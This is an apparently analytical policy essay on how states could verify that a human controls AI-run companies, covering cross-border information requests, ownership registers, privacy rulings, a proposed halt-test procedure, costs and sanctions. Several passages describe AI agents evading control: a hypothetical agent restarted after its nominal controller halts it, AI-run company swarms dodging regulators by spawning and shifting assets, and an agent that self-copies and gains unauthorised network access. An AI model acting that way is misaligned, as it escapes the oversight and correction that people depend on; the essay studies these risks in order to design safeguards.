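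Refusal can also hurt the wrong people. Suppose Harbour Lamps owes a warehouse worker 4,000 euros in wages and has 60,000 in the bank. If the company doesn't legally exist, the worker has no employer to sue, and it is unclear who owns the 60,000. Treating the company as a partnership would help if its members were solvent humans, but its only member is a foundation. In Überseering, the German courts' approach would have protected the builder from a claim over its paintwork.

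Many American states have a better solution for foreign companies that trade without registering. The company cannot sue in the state's courts until it registers, but its contracts remain valid and other people can sue it. A verifying state could treat a company that fails the human-control check the same way. The worker could claim his wages, but Harbour Lamps could not sue a customer who refused to pay. This would give the company a reason to produce a controller, although that reason would be weak if its customers always pay in advance.

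### Four channels for information

The verifying state needs facts before it decides about recognition. States have several established ways to request evidence from each other, but each is open only to certain officials and for certain purposes.

| Channel | Who may ask | Purpose | Time for an answer | Is "does a human control it?" admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax exchange on request | Tax authorities | Applying tax law | In the EU, three months, or six at most; elsewhere, an answer or progress report within 90 days | Yes, if it affects tax |
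| Financial intelligence units | Other such units | Analysing suspected money laundering, related crimes or terrorist financing | About one month | Only as part of a suspicion |
| Mutual legal assistance | Prosecutors and criminal courts | Investigating or trying a crime | About ten months; about four within most of the EU | Only if it helps to prove a crime |
| EU's linked ownership registers | Authorities, and for now banks, other financial firms and notaries | Mainly checks against money laundering | Often the same day | No, the system only supplies the existing entry |

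The times are targets, legal limits or averages, so difficult cases can take longer.

Tax authorities have the most useful channel. The main treaty, the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, requires states to exchange information that is "foreseeably relevant" to applying their tax laws (its central provisions are reproduced in the European Court of Human Rights' *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (2026)). This excludes fishing expeditions, in which an authority requests a large amount of data in the hope of finding something useful. In a 2020 case about similar EU rules, the Court of Justice accepted an order that named the holder of the information, the taxpayer and the period, and described the contracts, invoices and payments wanted without identifying each one. A request for Harbour Lamps' bank mandate and its payments in 2026 should therefore be acceptable,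 but a request for every company in the country that an AI agent might be running would almost certainly fail.

Control can be relevant to tax, as the cases about Mr and Mrs Wood and Vanda Gould show, so a tax authority can legitimately ask who gives the orders. But the verifying state must have a real tax question. The convention also generally requires the consent of the state that supplied the answer before it can be used for other purposes. The tax office might therefore learn that Clara is a figurehead but be unable to tell the officials considering the lease.

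A state cannot refuse a request merely because the information concerns ownership or because a bank or nominee holds it. It can refuse to reveal trade secrets, which might include the agent's instructions, or to supply information it could not obtain under its own law. It can also refuse if the requesting state has not first made reasonable efforts at home. The officials should therefore question Harbour Lamps before they write to anyone abroad, and keep a record of its answers.

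Banks report suspicious transactions to agencies called financial intelligence units. More than 170 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, which runs a secure network for exchanging information and advises members to reply to requests within a month where possible. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering directive sets a limit of five working days, or ten in exceptional cases, when the unit already holds the information or can look it up directly. Member states have until July 2027 to apply this rule.

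The answers come quickly, but they are normally intelligence to guide an investigation. The officials need permission to pass them to another agency, and may have to obtain the same facts again in a form that a court will accept. They also need grounds for suspicion to make a request. Having no human controller isn't money laundering, though a company with no identifiable owner and unexplained payments might justify a request.

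Mutual legal assistance can produce evidence for a trial, including witness statements and seized documents. A prosecutor usually sends the request to a central authority abroad, which checks it and passes it to a court or the police. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests. The European Investigation Order, which most EU states use among themselves, allows 30 days to accept a request and another 90 to carry it out.

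Searches and seizures often require dual criminality: the conduct must be a crime in both countries. If the verifying state makes it a crime to operate a company with no human controller, a state that sells such companies could truthfully reply that nobody has broken the law there. But lying to obtain a lease or a contract is a crime almost everywhere. If the verifying state first made Harbour Lamps sign a declaration that Clara could stop the agent, and the declaration was false, prosecutors would have a much better basis for a request.

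Evidence on servers has become easier to obtain within the EU. Since August 2026, authorities in most member states have been able to order a cloud company that serves EU customers to hand over data directly, normally within ten days, even if the company is based in another country. They still need a criminal case, and for the content of messages or prompts, the suspected offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

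### Searching the linked registers

The EU's Beneficial Ownership Registers Interconnection System (BORIS) connects national registers without copying them into a central database. According to Open Ownership's *Connecting ownership data*, it uses common company identifiers and message formats that the EU first developed for its ordinary business registers. A bank in Vienna can therefore get a company's entry from the German register.

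The system grew slowly. Only three jurisdictions had connected by June 2022, according to Mondaq's *Malta becomes one of the first EU member states to integrate*. By July 2026 Austrian users could search the registers of most member states, according to *Fachliche News 2026/01* (2026), a notice from Austria's finance ministry (Bundesministerium für Finanzen). Among private users, only banks, other financial institutions and notaries had access. The ministry did not expect other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, such as accountants, to get access before 2028.

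According to the European e-Justice Portal's *General information on finding beneficial owners*, a user searches by the company's name or registration number, pays any fee the country charges, and downloads the entry within six days of its delivery. Users cannot search by a person's name, so an official could not use the system to learn whether Clara fronts 400 other companies. The entry also repeats any errors in the national register. If it lists her as senior manager because nobody could find an owner, the official still does not know who owns the company.

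Officials outside the EU have fewer options. The 2024 directive allows foreign anti-money-laundering authorities to request ownership information if they need it for a specific case. A foreign official who only wants to know whether a prospective tenant has a human controller would probably not qualify.

Delays can add up when each answer reveals the next place to ask. Suppose the registering state takes 90 days to disclose the foundation, the foundation's state takes another 90 to name a company on its board, and a third state takes 90 more to report that the company belongs to a trust. After nine months, the officials still have not identified a human, while an agent can open a new account and move the money in an afternoon. If each step required mutual legal assistance and took ten months, the same three requests would take two and a half years.

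### Public registers and private lives

A public register avoids most of this delay because a foreign official can consult it without asking anyone. In 2018, campaigners in the Czech Republic discovered through neighbouring Slovakia's public register that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) cites this as an example of what public access can achieve.

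The EU required public access to beneficial ownership registers from 2018, but the Court of Justice struck the requirement down in November 2022. The case came from Luxembourg, where a company and a beneficial owner wanted to keep their details from the general public. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify even serious interference with privacy, and that public access could help. But the *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) found that public access interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary. Under the earlier rules, authorities and banks could see the data, and anyone else had to demonstrate a legitimate interest. The court did not think the benefits of opening the registers to everyone outweighed the additional intrusion.

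At least eight countries suspended public access immediately after the EU Court of Justice's ruling, and where registers stayed open, journalists often had to identify themselves, pay fees or download entries one at a time, according to Transparency International EU. As Open Ownership's *Statement on Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) judgement* (2022) stresses, the ruling struck down access "in all cases" for any member of the public. It did not forbid every form of public access.

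In May 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the limits in two rulings issued on the same day. The first held that a state may give people with a legitimate interest access to ownership data about trusts and similar arrangements. Beneficial owners can seek an exemption if disclosure would expose them to risks such as kidnapping or blackmail, and they must be able to get interim protection from a court if an official refuses the exemption (*Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-684/24 and C-685/24*, 2026). The second, in separate cases about sanctions, allowed authorities to infer control of a trust's assets from the facts, including personal relationships and needlessly complex structures. In *Finally the European Court of Justice cracks down on trusts* (2026), the Tax Justice Network considers the sanctions ruling the more important development. That ruling would help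 officials who suspected that Walter controlled the foundation's board through old friends.

The September ruling, Jautiva, had the opposite outcome. Seventeen minority shareholders had challenged a Latvian law that put the details of every shareholder in a public limited company online. Anonymous users could download these details in bulk, including names, identification numbers, email addresses and identity document numbers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) holds that EU company law does not require such publication and that data protection law forbids it unless access is subject to conditions such as a legitimate interest.

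Knobel objects that nobody can verify a beneficial owner without knowing who owns each company in the chain. Even a 1 per cent shareholding can matter, because its holder decides every vote if two feuding shareholders have 49.5 per cent each. He also points out a contradiction in the ruling. EU law still requires public companies to publish the founding documents that name their first shareholders, so founders get less privacy than people who buy shares later.

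His argument that disclosure does no harm is weaker. He writes that shareholder data has been online for decades in countries from Latvia to New Zealand without evidence of misuse. Transparency International EU thinks fears of kidnapping are overstated because registers don't show a person's net worth. But victims of fraud rarely know where the criminal found their details. In Northern Ireland, criminals used other people's personal details to form companies. A downloadable file of names and identity document numbers would help anyone who wanted to invent a plausible director, human or AI. Publication also can't be undone, as the court emphasised, because nobody can recall the copies.

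Privacy and transparency conflict less if states choose carefully what to publish. The verifying state needs to know who Clara is and which shares she holds, but her passport number need not be public. Jautiva protects personal data, which should not prevent a register from naming the companies and foundations that hold shares. Anyone could then follow the chain of ownership until it reached a human, whose name might be confidential. But an outsider who finds a blank at the end of the chain cannot tell whether a name has been withheld or the register has no human on record. A register could solve this by publishing a note that it holds a verified human's details, without naming the person.

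### Asking for a legitimate interest

After the 2022 ruling, the EU went back to limiting public access to people with a legitimate interest. Its 2024 directive presumes that journalists, campaigners and academics working on money laundering or related crimes have one, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer such requests within 12 working days, according to a guide to the directive by Kyckr, a company that sells register data. If every country complied, a journalist could get an answer about an owner faster than a tax authority can.

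Progress has been uneven. The Czech Republic closed its public register in December 2025 until it could introduce the new system, according to Kyckr. Italy limited private access the same month to people with a "relevant and differentiated legal interest", according to A&O Shearman's *Operation of the register of beneficial owners*. Knobel reports a more troubling case from Argentina, where the registry restricted access to shareholder information while a former vice president was under investigation for corruption. Journalists and legislators investigating him had to go to court because the registry decided they had no legitimate interest.

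A legitimate-interest test is reasonable in principle, but the official who applies it may work for the government that the applicant wants to investigate. The test is also poorly suited to uncontrolled companies, because someone who suspects that no human controls Harbour Lamps may not suspect any crime, and would struggle to justify access to an anti-money-laundering register.

### Bank records and lawyers' files

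Human rights law also limits what banks may reveal, though less than headlines suggest. In January 2026, in Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by five votes to two that Italy had violated two taxpayers' privacy when its tax authority obtained their bank records. Italian circulars contained sensible criteria for such requests, but officials did not have to follow them or give reasons, and the taxpayers had no effective way to challenge the decision.

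The court required binding conditions, reasons and a later independent review, but not a judge's advance approval or prior warning to taxpayers. It repeated that bank data deserves less protection than intimate information, and told Italy to take international tax cooperation into account when reforming its law. The Tax Justice Network's *The European Court of Human Rights has upheld the weaponisation of privacy* (2026) is therefore too gloomy in treating the judgment as another victory for secrecy. A verifying state that can explain why it needs Harbour Lamps' mandate should be able to meet the court's conditions.

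Notification could be a bigger practical problem. Italian law requires a bank to tell the customer immediately when it receives such a request, and the tax convention lets states inform their residents before sending information abroad. Clara might not read the bank's letter for a week, but an agent with access to her inbox would read it within seconds and could empty the account before the bank finished its reply. Officials who fear this should ask for a freeze at the same time, which generally requires a court and stronger evidence.

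Lawyers' files have much stronger protection. In 2024 the Court of Justice sided with a Luxembourg law firm that had refused to hand over its files on advice about acquiring companies, which the Spanish tax authority had requested. The court held that confidentiality between lawyer and client covers this kind of advice, not just work for a trial. The lawyers who designed the foundation above Harbour Lamps may know whether anyone can replace its board, but officials usually won't be able to get their advice. Officials can still ask the foundation for its deed, since a document does not become secret when a lawyer has a copy.

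Data protection law adds further conditions. The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation says requests from public authorities should be written, reasoned and occasional, and should not cover an entire filing system. These conditions suit an inquiry into one suspicious company but would obstruct screening every company on a foreign register for signs of AI control. Sending personal data outside the EU requires a separate legal basis.

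The regulation gives privacy rights to humans, but not to AI agents or to companies as such. If Harbour Lamps had no human controller, there would be no controller's privacy to protect, though its logs would still contain information about customers and staff. But officials can only find out whether it has a human controller by asking, and until they have an answer they must assume that it might.

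### Countries that live on company fees

The quality of an answer also depends on how willing the registering state is to give one. Delaware relies heavily on company fees, but the British Virgin Islands rely on them even more. They have fewer than 50,000 inhabitants and several hundred thousand companies. Financial services, chiefly company registration, have supplied more than half of government revenue. Such a government can lose a lot of revenue by offending its customers, most of whom live abroad.

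American states have competed for companies for well over a century. Big businesses favoured New Jersey in the 1890s, but in 1913 it tightened its law and companies moved to Delaware, which had copied the earlier, more permissive version. Delaware still faces this competition. In March 2025, after several well-known companies had left or threatened to leave, it made transactions easier for controlling shareholders to defend in court.

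The threat of losing customers can also improve a registering state's law, because businesses value good courts and predictable rules. Delaware attracts companies in large part because of its judges. A reputation for cooperation might attract customers who need foreign banks to trust them. But competition for customers who pay for discretion is dangerous, because a state can't offer discretion if it gives foreign governments prompt, detailed replies.

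Knobel would change owners' incentives instead. Disclosure has been a condition of limited liability since the middle of the nineteenth century, according to The Irish Times' *Amendment needed following ECJ’s ruling on corporate transparency* (2023). Knobel thinks this arrangement has failed because a shareholder can vote and collect dividends without appearing on an ownership register. He proposes that shareholders pay a company's unpaid debts in proportion to their holdings, which would give creditors a reason to find out who they are. If Ana held 20 per cent of Harbour Lamps and it left debts of 100,000 euros, she would owe 20,000. But creditors would collect nothing from a closed loop of companies with no human behind it, and the rule might make such a loop more attractive to someone who wanted to avoid the debts.

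AI-run companies would add little to Delaware's income at first. The Delaware General Assembly's draft limits the application fee for the proposed trial to the programme's costs. If each AI-run company paid 1,000 dollars a year after that, Delaware would need 20,000 of them to raise its two billion dollars of company revenue by 1 per cent. It therefore has no strong financial reason yet to protect one that behaves badly. A small country that specialised in such companies and had little else to sell would have a stronger reason.

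Under the draft, Delaware's administrator would have 10 business days to review an application, and the committee would normally decide within 30 days. The draft would allow the confidential file to be shared with a foreign supervisor, either once or under an agreement to share regularly, but it sets no deadline for replying. A foreign tax authority that used the ordinary 90-day standard might still be waiting for information two months after the company started trading.

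A registering state that did not want to help would rarely need to refuse a request. It could ask the verifying state to clarify the request, translate the attachments or explain again why the information was relevant. It could avoid collecting the information and then truthfully reply that it had none. It could also reply promptly with something the officials already knew, such as that Clara is the director.

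Delay alone is poor evidence of bad faith, because an honest registry with three employees may also be slow. Officials would learn more by comparing how long the same registry takes to answer different requests. If it can form a company in a day and confirm a director's name in a week, but needs a year to identify who can replace that director, a staff shortage is probably not the whole explanation.

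## Putting an international procedure together

Officials with doubts about Harbour Lamps can already question its bank, its director and several foreign governments. But no treaty specifies the order of these enquiries, a general deadline for answers, or what officials may conclude if nobody replies. A workable procedure would need about seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Time limit | Closest precedent |
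|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The company names a human who can direct it and stop its AI agent, and that person signs | At registration and after any relevant change | Ownership filings; the oath in Delaware's draft |
| Certificate | The registering state checks the person's identity, watches her halt the agent and certifies the result | Expires after 12 months | Annual filings; signed company credentials |
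| Query | The verifying state sends questions to the company and the registering state | 10 days | Tax requests |
| Challenge | Officials interview the named person and have her halt the agent again | Three days' notice | Arms inspections |
| Finding | Officials find human control established, not established or refuted | 20 days | Ratings of whole countries |
| Appeal | A panel from other states reviews the finding | 30 days to file, 30 to decide | National courts |
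| Consequences | Banks, public buyers and courts act on the finding | After any appeal | Penalties for unregistered companies |

The sequence, the time limits and the three grades are a proposal that no state has adopted. The certificate and the halt demonstration are the newest parts of the procedure. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, an applicant would swear that it can terminate its agent, but no one would have to observe a test. The draft would also let Delaware's committee agree with foreign regulators to admit each other's approved companies, which is a start toward a certificate that works abroad.

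The certificate needs an expiry date because control can end suddenly. A passport can stay valid for ten years because Clara's identity won't change, but she loses control of the agent as soon as somebody changes the password. Twelve months is a compromise between keeping the certificate accurate and burdening companies with renewals. The certificate should end early if the company gets a new director, owner or AI manager.

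### Who has to prove what

The company should bear the burden of proof, because showing that somebody can stop the agent is far easier than showing that nobody can. Arms inspectors face a similar imbalance. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives an inspected state the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance.

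Before officials challenge a company, they should have to give a written reason for doubting that humans control it, or show that they picked it at random. A state that requests a chemical weapons inspection must also supply the information behind its concern, and may have to pay part of the cost if it abuses the right to request one. Without such a rule, a government could use challenges to protect its own companies from foreign competition.

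If Harbour Lamps does not reply, officials should find control "not established", because there may be no human to read the letter or Clara may have moved house. They should find control "refuted" only if they have positive evidence that the declaration is false, such as payments that continue after Clara has ordered them to stop.

Harbour Lamps cannot make a foreign registry reply, so a registry's silence should not count against the company. Other states should instead place less trust in that registry's certificates. A registry could not protect a company by staying silent, because the company would still have to produce its own evidence.

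The appeal should go to people who did not make the finding. Delaware's draft is a poor model. Its administrator could suspend a participant immediately on reasonable suspicion, and the participant could appeal to the committee, but no court could review the committee's decision under the ordinary administrative procedure. Firms that volunteer for a trial program may accept those terms, but a foreign company that never volunteered would have good reason to distrust them.

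### Three inspection systems

International bodies already check compliance in several ways, though none of them checks who controls a company's software.

| | What it inspects | Speed | If a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF evaluations | A country's laws and their results | Six-year cycle | Poor ratings and possible listing |
| Global Forum reviews | How well a country exchanges tax information | A year or more per review | Poor rating, which can lead to listing by others |
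| Chemical weapons challenge | One site | Days | The report records the lack of access |

In FATF's current round, each country is due to report on its progress three years after its evaluation. Countries with the most serious shortcomings go to a review group instead. According to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025), such a country has a year under observation before the group drafts an action plan with it. The country joins the "grey list" when it makes a high-level political commitment to the plan. To leave the list, it needs a successful on-site visit and a consensus of FATF's members. FATF amended the underlying procedures (FATF, 2022) in June 2026.

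Listing is a serious threat because it makes foreign banks warier of the whole country, but it is far too slow to deal with a single company. If a registry stopped checking declarations the month after its country's evaluation, three years might pass before the next scheduled report.

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes has more than 170 members, who review one another. Its most useful technique is to ask a country's treaty partners how long they waited for answers and whether the answers helped. A country whose registry always replied promptly, but said only that Clara is the director, would probably get poor reports from its partners, even if its laws were excellent.

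The Chemical Weapons Convention is much faster. A state with doubts about another can ask it for clarification, and the other state must answer within 10 days. The first state can also demand an inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The treaty organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither state takes part in the vote.

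Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they may then stay for 84 hours, so the visit should take about eight days in all. No inspector may be a national of the requesting state or the inspected state. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but if it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means. A draft report is due 20 days after the inspection.

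These rules would suit a company that wants to protect its trade secrets. For example, Harbour Lamps could refuse to reveal its agent's instructions if it let an inspector confirm who had last edited them. But challenge inspections have no record of success. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described such a request as uncharted territory because no state had ever made one. Governments are reluctant to request an inspection because doing so means accusing another government of hiding chemical weapons. A state that challenged Harbour Lamps would be accusing only the company, so states would probably be more willing to use the procedure.

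A sensible procedure would borrow from all three. Country reviews would show how reliable a registering state's certificates are, based mainly on its partners' experience. Challenges would deal with individual companies.

### Putting a number on reasonable certainty

Suppose, for illustration, that one company in 1,000 has no human controller. A test catches 90 per cent of these companies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. If the test flags a company, the chance that no human controls it is

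(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 4.3%

The chance is low because human-controlled companies are so common that 2 per cent of them far outnumber the companies the test is meant to find. Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, as Quinn reported. The table shows what would happen if officials there tested every one, retested those that failed, and then gave a third test to those that failed again.

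| Tests failed | Companies with no controller | Companies wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged company has no controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,070 | about 46,000 | 4% |
| Two | 1,863 | 919 | 67% |
| Three | 1,677 | 18 | 99% |

Officials who acted on a single flag would therefore disrupt about 46,000 businesses by mistake. The third test nearly eliminates these errors, but by then 623 of the 2,300 companies without a controller in this example have gone undetected because they passed at least one test.

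Officials could treat a probability of 95 per cent as reasonable certainty that a declaration is false. On these figures, a finding of "refuted" would take three flags. Civil courts in many countries decide ordinary claims on any probability over 50 per cent, but a higher threshold is fairer here because a business could lose its bank account as a result of the finding.

Control could count as "established" if the chance that the company has no human controller is no more than 1 per cent and the named human has passed a test. Without the second condition, a company that nobody has examined would qualify, because its chance starts at only 0.1 per cent. If Harbour Lamps failed the first test and passed the second, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent, and officials could find control established. If it failed two tests and passed the third, the chance would be 17 per cent, and the finding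 would be "not established".

All this assumes that the tests fail for unrelated reasons. That isn't true of a coached figurehead, because the same preparation gets her through every test. Suppose one uncontrolled company in ten hires a director and drills her in the likely questions, the passwords and the halt procedure, and every test catches the other nine. Each test still catches 90 per cent of uncontrolled companies, but 100 in 1,000 pass all three, compared with one in 1,000 if the errors were independent. A fourth test of the same kind would catch none of those 100. More companies would also pass as they learned what officials ask.

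Hidden controllers cause the opposite mistake. If Walter secretly runs Harbour Lamps and Clara cannot stop the agent, the company fails every test of Clara's control, although a human controls it. Suppose one in 1,000 human-controlled companies has a hidden controller like Walter. After three flags, the chance that no human controls the company is then 42 per cent instead of 99 per cent. Officials can still be confident that Clara's declaration is false. The finding should therefore state only whether the person named in the declaration controls the company, and leave open whether somebody else does.

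Officials can make the tests more independent of each other by using different sources. An interview and a halt demonstration both depend on Clara, but the bank's record of who can change the mandate and the hosting company's list of administrators do not.

### Companies by the thousand

A procedure that can check one lamp shop might fail if it had to check 10,000. GovTech reported that Delaware's Secretary of State thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the process. But a human with an AI agent can form companies in bulk, and *Global Shell Games* found many incorporation agents who asked few questions.

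Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre describe how this might look in a paper that Hoel announced on 2 December in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026). *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), an article for Help Net Security, summarises their scenario. Thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and forms new ones to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person overwhelms a computer network with fake identities. In this scenario, however, each identity is a real company with the right to sue.

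The scenario is imaginary, but it needs no new technology, and the costs favour the attacker. If forming a company costs 100 euros and challenging one costs 6,000, a group that spends 50,000 euros on 500 companies could force officials to spend three million. Some companies might also disappear before officials reached them, and a ten-day deadline is useless against a company that lasts a week. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a "suicidal corporation", which carries out a task for its creator and then ceases to exist.

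Evidence can also disappear. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, an AI agent makes 17 copies of itself to improve a slow home internet connection and enlists other agents to help. Three months later, the FBI calls about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, but by then some of the agents involved no longer exist. A query should therefore require the company and its suppliers to preserve their logs immediately.

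The best defence is to require a certificate before a company can open a bank account, and to limit how many companies one human can vouch for. Software that copies itself to run more companies would then need more people to vouch for them. If the limit were 20, a group of 500 companies would need 25 people. If an agent offered each figurehead 500 euros a month, they would cost 12,500 euros a month in total. A corporate group with hundreds of subsidiaries could count as one company if its parent accepted liability for all of them.

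Findings should also carry over to a new company when the money moves there, since an agent has little use for a new company with an empty account. If Harbour Lamps moved its cash to a new company during a challenge, the challenge should apply to the new company too. Delaware's trial would have its own slower but effective safeguard, since each new use of an agent would need a separate application and fee.

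### What the checks would cost

Suppose 100,000 foreign companies trade in a verifying state, and 100 of them have no human controller. Screening a company's papers costs 100 euros, an interview with a halt demonstration costs 6,000, and obtaining records from banks and hosting companies costs 10,000. These prices are guesses. Each test is as accurate as the test described earlier, and their errors are independent.

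Screening everyone costs 10 million euros and flags 2,088 companies. Challenging those costs another 12.5 million and leaves 121 still flagged, and checking their outside records costs 1.2 million. In total, the state spends nearly 24 million euros to identify 73 companies with no controller, or about 325,000 euros each. About 2,000 companies with human controllers also go through a challenge. If each spent 5,000 euros on lawyers, travel and lost time, that would add 10 million.

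Challenging every company without screening first would cost 600 million euros, so officials have to choose companies either at random or by warning signs, such as circular ownership or a director with dozens of other posts. Suppose the 5,000 companies with the most warning signs include 60 of the 100 that have no controller. Testing these 5,000 would catch 54 of the 60 on average, while testing 5,000 random companies would catch four or five. A flag would also be stronger evidence in the high-risk group than in a random one. A high-risk company flagged once has a 35 per cent chance of having no controller, and one flagged twice has a 96 per cent chance, which is enough for a finding without the expensive third test.

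Risk-based checks are clearly better at first, but they get worse as companies learn to avoid the warning signs. Officials who looked only at circular ownership would never discover that agents had switched to foundations. Random checks reveal such changes, and they are the only way to find out whether the true rate is close to one in 1,000. Many are needed, however, because at that rate a random sample of 1,000 companies would contain no uncontrolled company 37 per cent of the time. A reasonable division would be four-fifths risk-based checks and one-fifth random.

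Sampling can also reduce the work each challenge takes. Hoel and Aguirre warn that an AI-run company's reasoning logs could run to millions or billions of documents. Chemical weapons inspectors who cannot see every building may agree to enter a certain number and choose which ones. Officials could choose days from an agent's logs in the same way. The company must not know the dates in advance.

### Harbour Lamps under challenge

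Harbour Lamps applies to lease its warehouse on 1 March. The company, Clara, the bank and the agent's servers are still in four different countries. The bank and the servers are in EU member states, and the verifying state is also an EU member. The company presents a nine-month-old certificate that names Clara. Screening flags the company because a foundation owns it and Clara is a director of 18 other companies.

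On 2 March the officials ask who can change the bank mandate, who administers the agent's account and who can replace Clara. Harbour Lamps replies within 10 days. It sends the mandate and the foundation's deed, and states without proof that Clara administers the agent's account. The registering state confirms that Clara is the director, which the officials already knew.

They issue a challenge on 16 March, and Clara flies in three days later. She knows the rent and the bestselling lamps, but not why the company turned down a cheaper warehouse. She then halts the agent. The bank confirms, with the company's permission, that payments have stopped, but they start again forty minutes later.

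This may have an innocent explanation, because many servers restart crashed programs automatically and Clara may not have known. On 8 April the officials therefore find control not established and offer her another attempt. Harbour Lamps switches off the automatic restart. On 14 April Clara halts the agent again, and somebody logs in and restarts it by hand.

The officials now have positive evidence that Clara cannot stop the company, and on 20 April they find her declaration refuted. A false declaration is a crime, so a prosecutor orders the hosting company to hand over its access records. The records arrive within ten days and show that Walter restarted the agent from his home.

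Harbour Lamps appeals on 5 May and files a new declaration, which names Walter. The panel upholds the finding about Clara but lets Walter take the test. On 4 June he halts the agent, and it stays halted until he restarts it. The company gets a new certificate but is fined for the false declaration, and it gets its warehouse three months late. Clara and Walter may each face criminal proceedings.

The result depended on where the servers were. If they had been outside the EU, with a provider that did no business in the EU, the prosecutor would probably have needed mutual legal assistance, which takes about ten months. The officials would still have refuted Clara's declaration in April, but they wouldn't have known about Walter unless he came forward. He had a strong reason to, because the company could not have its warehouse without him.

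### Making a finding matter

A finding has little effect unless it has consequences in more than one country. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that updated FATF standards could cut AI-run companies off from banks. This is the most powerful sanction available, since few businesses can pay wages or rent without an account, and banks already check their customers. It is also the easiest to overdo, because a bank that earns 200 euros a year from a small account and fears a large fine will close the account at the first doubt. Banks should act only on a finding. If they acted on a first flag, about 96 per cent of the customers they dropped would have a human controller.

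Exclusion from public contracts is easier to justify, because a government that is paying can reasonably ask who it is dealing with. It also requires little cooperation from other countries. But it affects only companies that want to sell to governments, and a group of AI-run companies that defrauds consumers does not need government contracts.

Refusing to recognise a company at all would harm its creditors and employees, so it is better to bar it from suing, as many American states do with unregistered foreign companies. Delaware's draft has a similar penalty for an AI company that does not pay its annual tax.

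These sanctions work best when they are proportionate to the finding. If officials have not established that a human controls a company, it could keep its bank account, with a limit on payments, but lose access to public contracts. If officials have refuted a company's declaration, it could also lose the right to sue, and its bank could restrict it to paying wages, taxes and existing debts. In both cases the restrictions should end as soon as a human passes the test.

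Dissolution is the most drastic remedy. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run corporations pose no off-switch problem, because the state that created a corporation can dissolve it. Dissolution ends the corporation, but its software can carry on in another one, and a verifying state cannot dissolve a foreign company. Delaware's draft offers a way around the second problem by letting any creditor ask a court to dissolve an AI company for cause, such as too little capital or unlawful activities. A foreign landlord owed rent could presumably apply, even if Delaware's officials chose not to act.

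### A liable human and enough capital

A state could avoid most of this work by requiring every AI-run company to have a liable human and enough money to pay for the damage it might do. Victims care more about compensation than about who controls the company's systems. If identifying each uncontrolled company costs 325,000 euros, and the average one does less damage than that, compulsory insurance may be better value than searching for them.

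Several existing rules and proposals take this approach. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a claim by arguing that the system acted on its own, as Markovic notes. Legal commentary on Argentina's bill, reported by The Next Web, describes a "human floor" under which a director who configures or supervises an AI system remains answerable for its conduct. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes placing each AI-run company under a human-controlled holding company that bears the ultimate liability. A pilot with EU companies is in development.

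*machine organizations*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that imprisoning a liable officer who exists only on paper does not change what the organisation does. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable human with real control as well as responsibility, but admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human. They also leave open how far one state may restrict companies formed in another.

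Capital can protect victims even if people lie about who is in charge, but a company's owners can weaken that protection by dividing the capital among several companies. Suppose Harbour Lamps holds 500,000 euros, and one of its lamps causes a fire that does 500,000 euros of damage. The victims can recover everything. If the owners had split the business into ten companies with 50,000 euros each, the victims could claim only from the company that sold the lamp, and 450,000 euros of damage would go unpaid.

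Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum 2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so capital requirements for each entity lose their effectiveness. Many of them also run on the same model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at once. An insurer can normally cover 1,000 lamp shops because they don't all burn down in the same week, but they might if the same model chose the wiring for all of them.

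Capital rules can fail to cover this kind of disaster. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years, or all but the worst one in 200. If a shared defect is likely to cause such a disaster once in 400 years, a company can meet the standard without setting aside anything for it, and gains almost nothing by preventing it. Zucca would make developers liable for harm that defects in their models cause, and require them to hold capital to pay for it. He would also add up liability across all entities under common control.

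Adding up liability would solve the problem of the ten lamp companies if a court could tell they belonged together. To do that, the court would have to find out who controls them, which the capital was supposed to make unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues' proposal has the same difficulty. It would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, and that depends partly on whether they could stop the agent.

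Capital and liability requirements are therefore a good minimum for every AI-run company, but they can replace a check on human control only where the possible damage is modest and the company stands alone. A single lamp shop with half a million euros of insurance could reasonably skip the halt demonstration, but a company that trades in industrial chemicals or a lamp shop with 499 sister companies should not.
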